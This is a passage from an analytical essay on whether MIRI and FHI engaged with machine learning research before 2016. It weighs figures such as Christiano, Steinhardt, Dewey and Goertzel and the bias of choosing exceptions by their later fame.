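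*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that critics treat as the start of the change, also fits this account. Of its six authors, Christiano had worked with MIRI since 2012, Steinhardt had argued with MIRI's leaders in 2013, and Amodei had taken part in a phone call about its work in 2011. On this view, MIRI, FHI and LessWrong were where people who understood machine learning encountered the problem of AI risk, argued about it and worked out what they would do differently. This kind of influence shows up in publications only later, so a count that ends in 2015 would miss most of it.

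This argument requires that these people already wanted more work on machine learning and that the institutes changed because of them. Steinhardt's and Evans's records strongly support the first point, but Christiano's papers from the period don't. The best evidence for the second is the agenda that Taylor led, but deep learning was advancing quickly and new funders had appeared, so MIRI might have moved in the same direction with someone else in Taylor's place.

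It's also unclear how much the critics within this circle owed to MIRI. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he disagreed with some of the first things he saw on MIRI's website. He thought AI safety was very important but didn't accept all of MIRI's views on self-improving machines, and he thought other researchers could take the same position. Someone with those views might well have worked on safety without MIRI.

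Some former insiders had more power over MIRI after they left than before. A reader replying to Soares in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* (So8res is Soares's username) points out that Dewey and Christiano, who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, had both worked with MIRI earlier. In 2017 Dewey published a critique of MIRI's work on agent design and suggested that learning from human behaviour might be more practical. This influence is documented, but it came too late to count towards the period before 2016.

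### The case that they were a periphery

A critic can accept almost all of these facts and still call the exceptions marginal. None of Legg, Steinhardt and Cannell had a post at the institutes or an entry on MIRI's list. Hibbard's interest did not begin with MIRI's technical programme, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* to 2002. Evans did most of his listed machine learning work elsewhere.

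Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Soares and Bostrom decided what MIRI and FHI worked on, and none of them wrote a work in the narrow count. That leaves one work each on practical machine learning by Dewey, Armstrong, Sotala and Evans, all from the last two years of the period. MIRI heard Steinhardt's objections twice within three months, and then hired two people to work on the theory he had doubts about.

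Jan Leike was the Future of Humanity Institute's Machine Learning Research Fellow in 2016, after the period in question. He had written his doctoral dissertation on reinforcement learning under Marcus Hutter and was working on a joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind, so his was the kind of appointment a critic would have looked for.

This argument depends on when and where people did the work and on who was in charge. The dates are convincing for practical methods but less so for idealised learners, because Dewey and Hibbard published on those in 2011 and 2012. "Periphery" is also an odd word for institutes this small. MIRI had three full-time researchers in 2014, so one more would have been a quarter of the team. It would also be strange to call Armstrong an outsider, since he had been at FHI for years, belonged to MIRI's wider circle, and wrote one of the few clear examples of machine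 learning on either list.

The critic has the stronger argument for the years before 2016, because the criticism is about what the institutes produced, and the exceptions had little effect on that. The defender's argument is stronger as an explanation of what happened next, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the earlier years, because someone helping to change an institute in 2016 is, if anything, evidence that it needed changing.

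### Choosing exceptions by their later fame

Both sides tend to remember the people who later became important. Amodei's 2013 conversation with MIRI stands out because of what he did afterwards. If he had stayed in biophysics, few people would cite it as evidence that MIRI was in touch with machine learning.

Lists of affiliations make this worse when they leave out dates. AI Watch ranks Christiano first among the people it tracks, with ten organisations, including MIRI and FHI. At least four of these affiliations (OpenAI, Ought, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center) date from after 2015. Someone who saw only the list could easily take him for a machine learning researcher who had been central all along.

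A reader who knew MIRI only through the usual exceptions would think that work on learning was about four times as common among its authors as it was. Six of the ten people in the table are among the 47 authors on MIRI's list, and four of those six (67 per cent) wrote something in the broad count. Four of the other 41 authors did (10 per cent), making eight of the 47 in all (17 per cent). Of the 47, only Sotala wrote anything in the narrow count (own count).

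Selecting by fame can also leave out people who would help the defence. The ten don't include Ben Goertzel, who became MIRI's director of research in 2007, a more senior research post than any of them held. In 2008 MIRI helped to found OpenCog, his project to build a general AI, and Google paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. OpenCog remained central to his work at MIRI until 2010. It was a cognitive architecture, a design for how the parts of a mind fit together, so how much of it was machine learning depends on which parts one looks at. But it was an attempt to build a working system, led by someone with real authority. Goertzel has no entries on MIRI's publication list.
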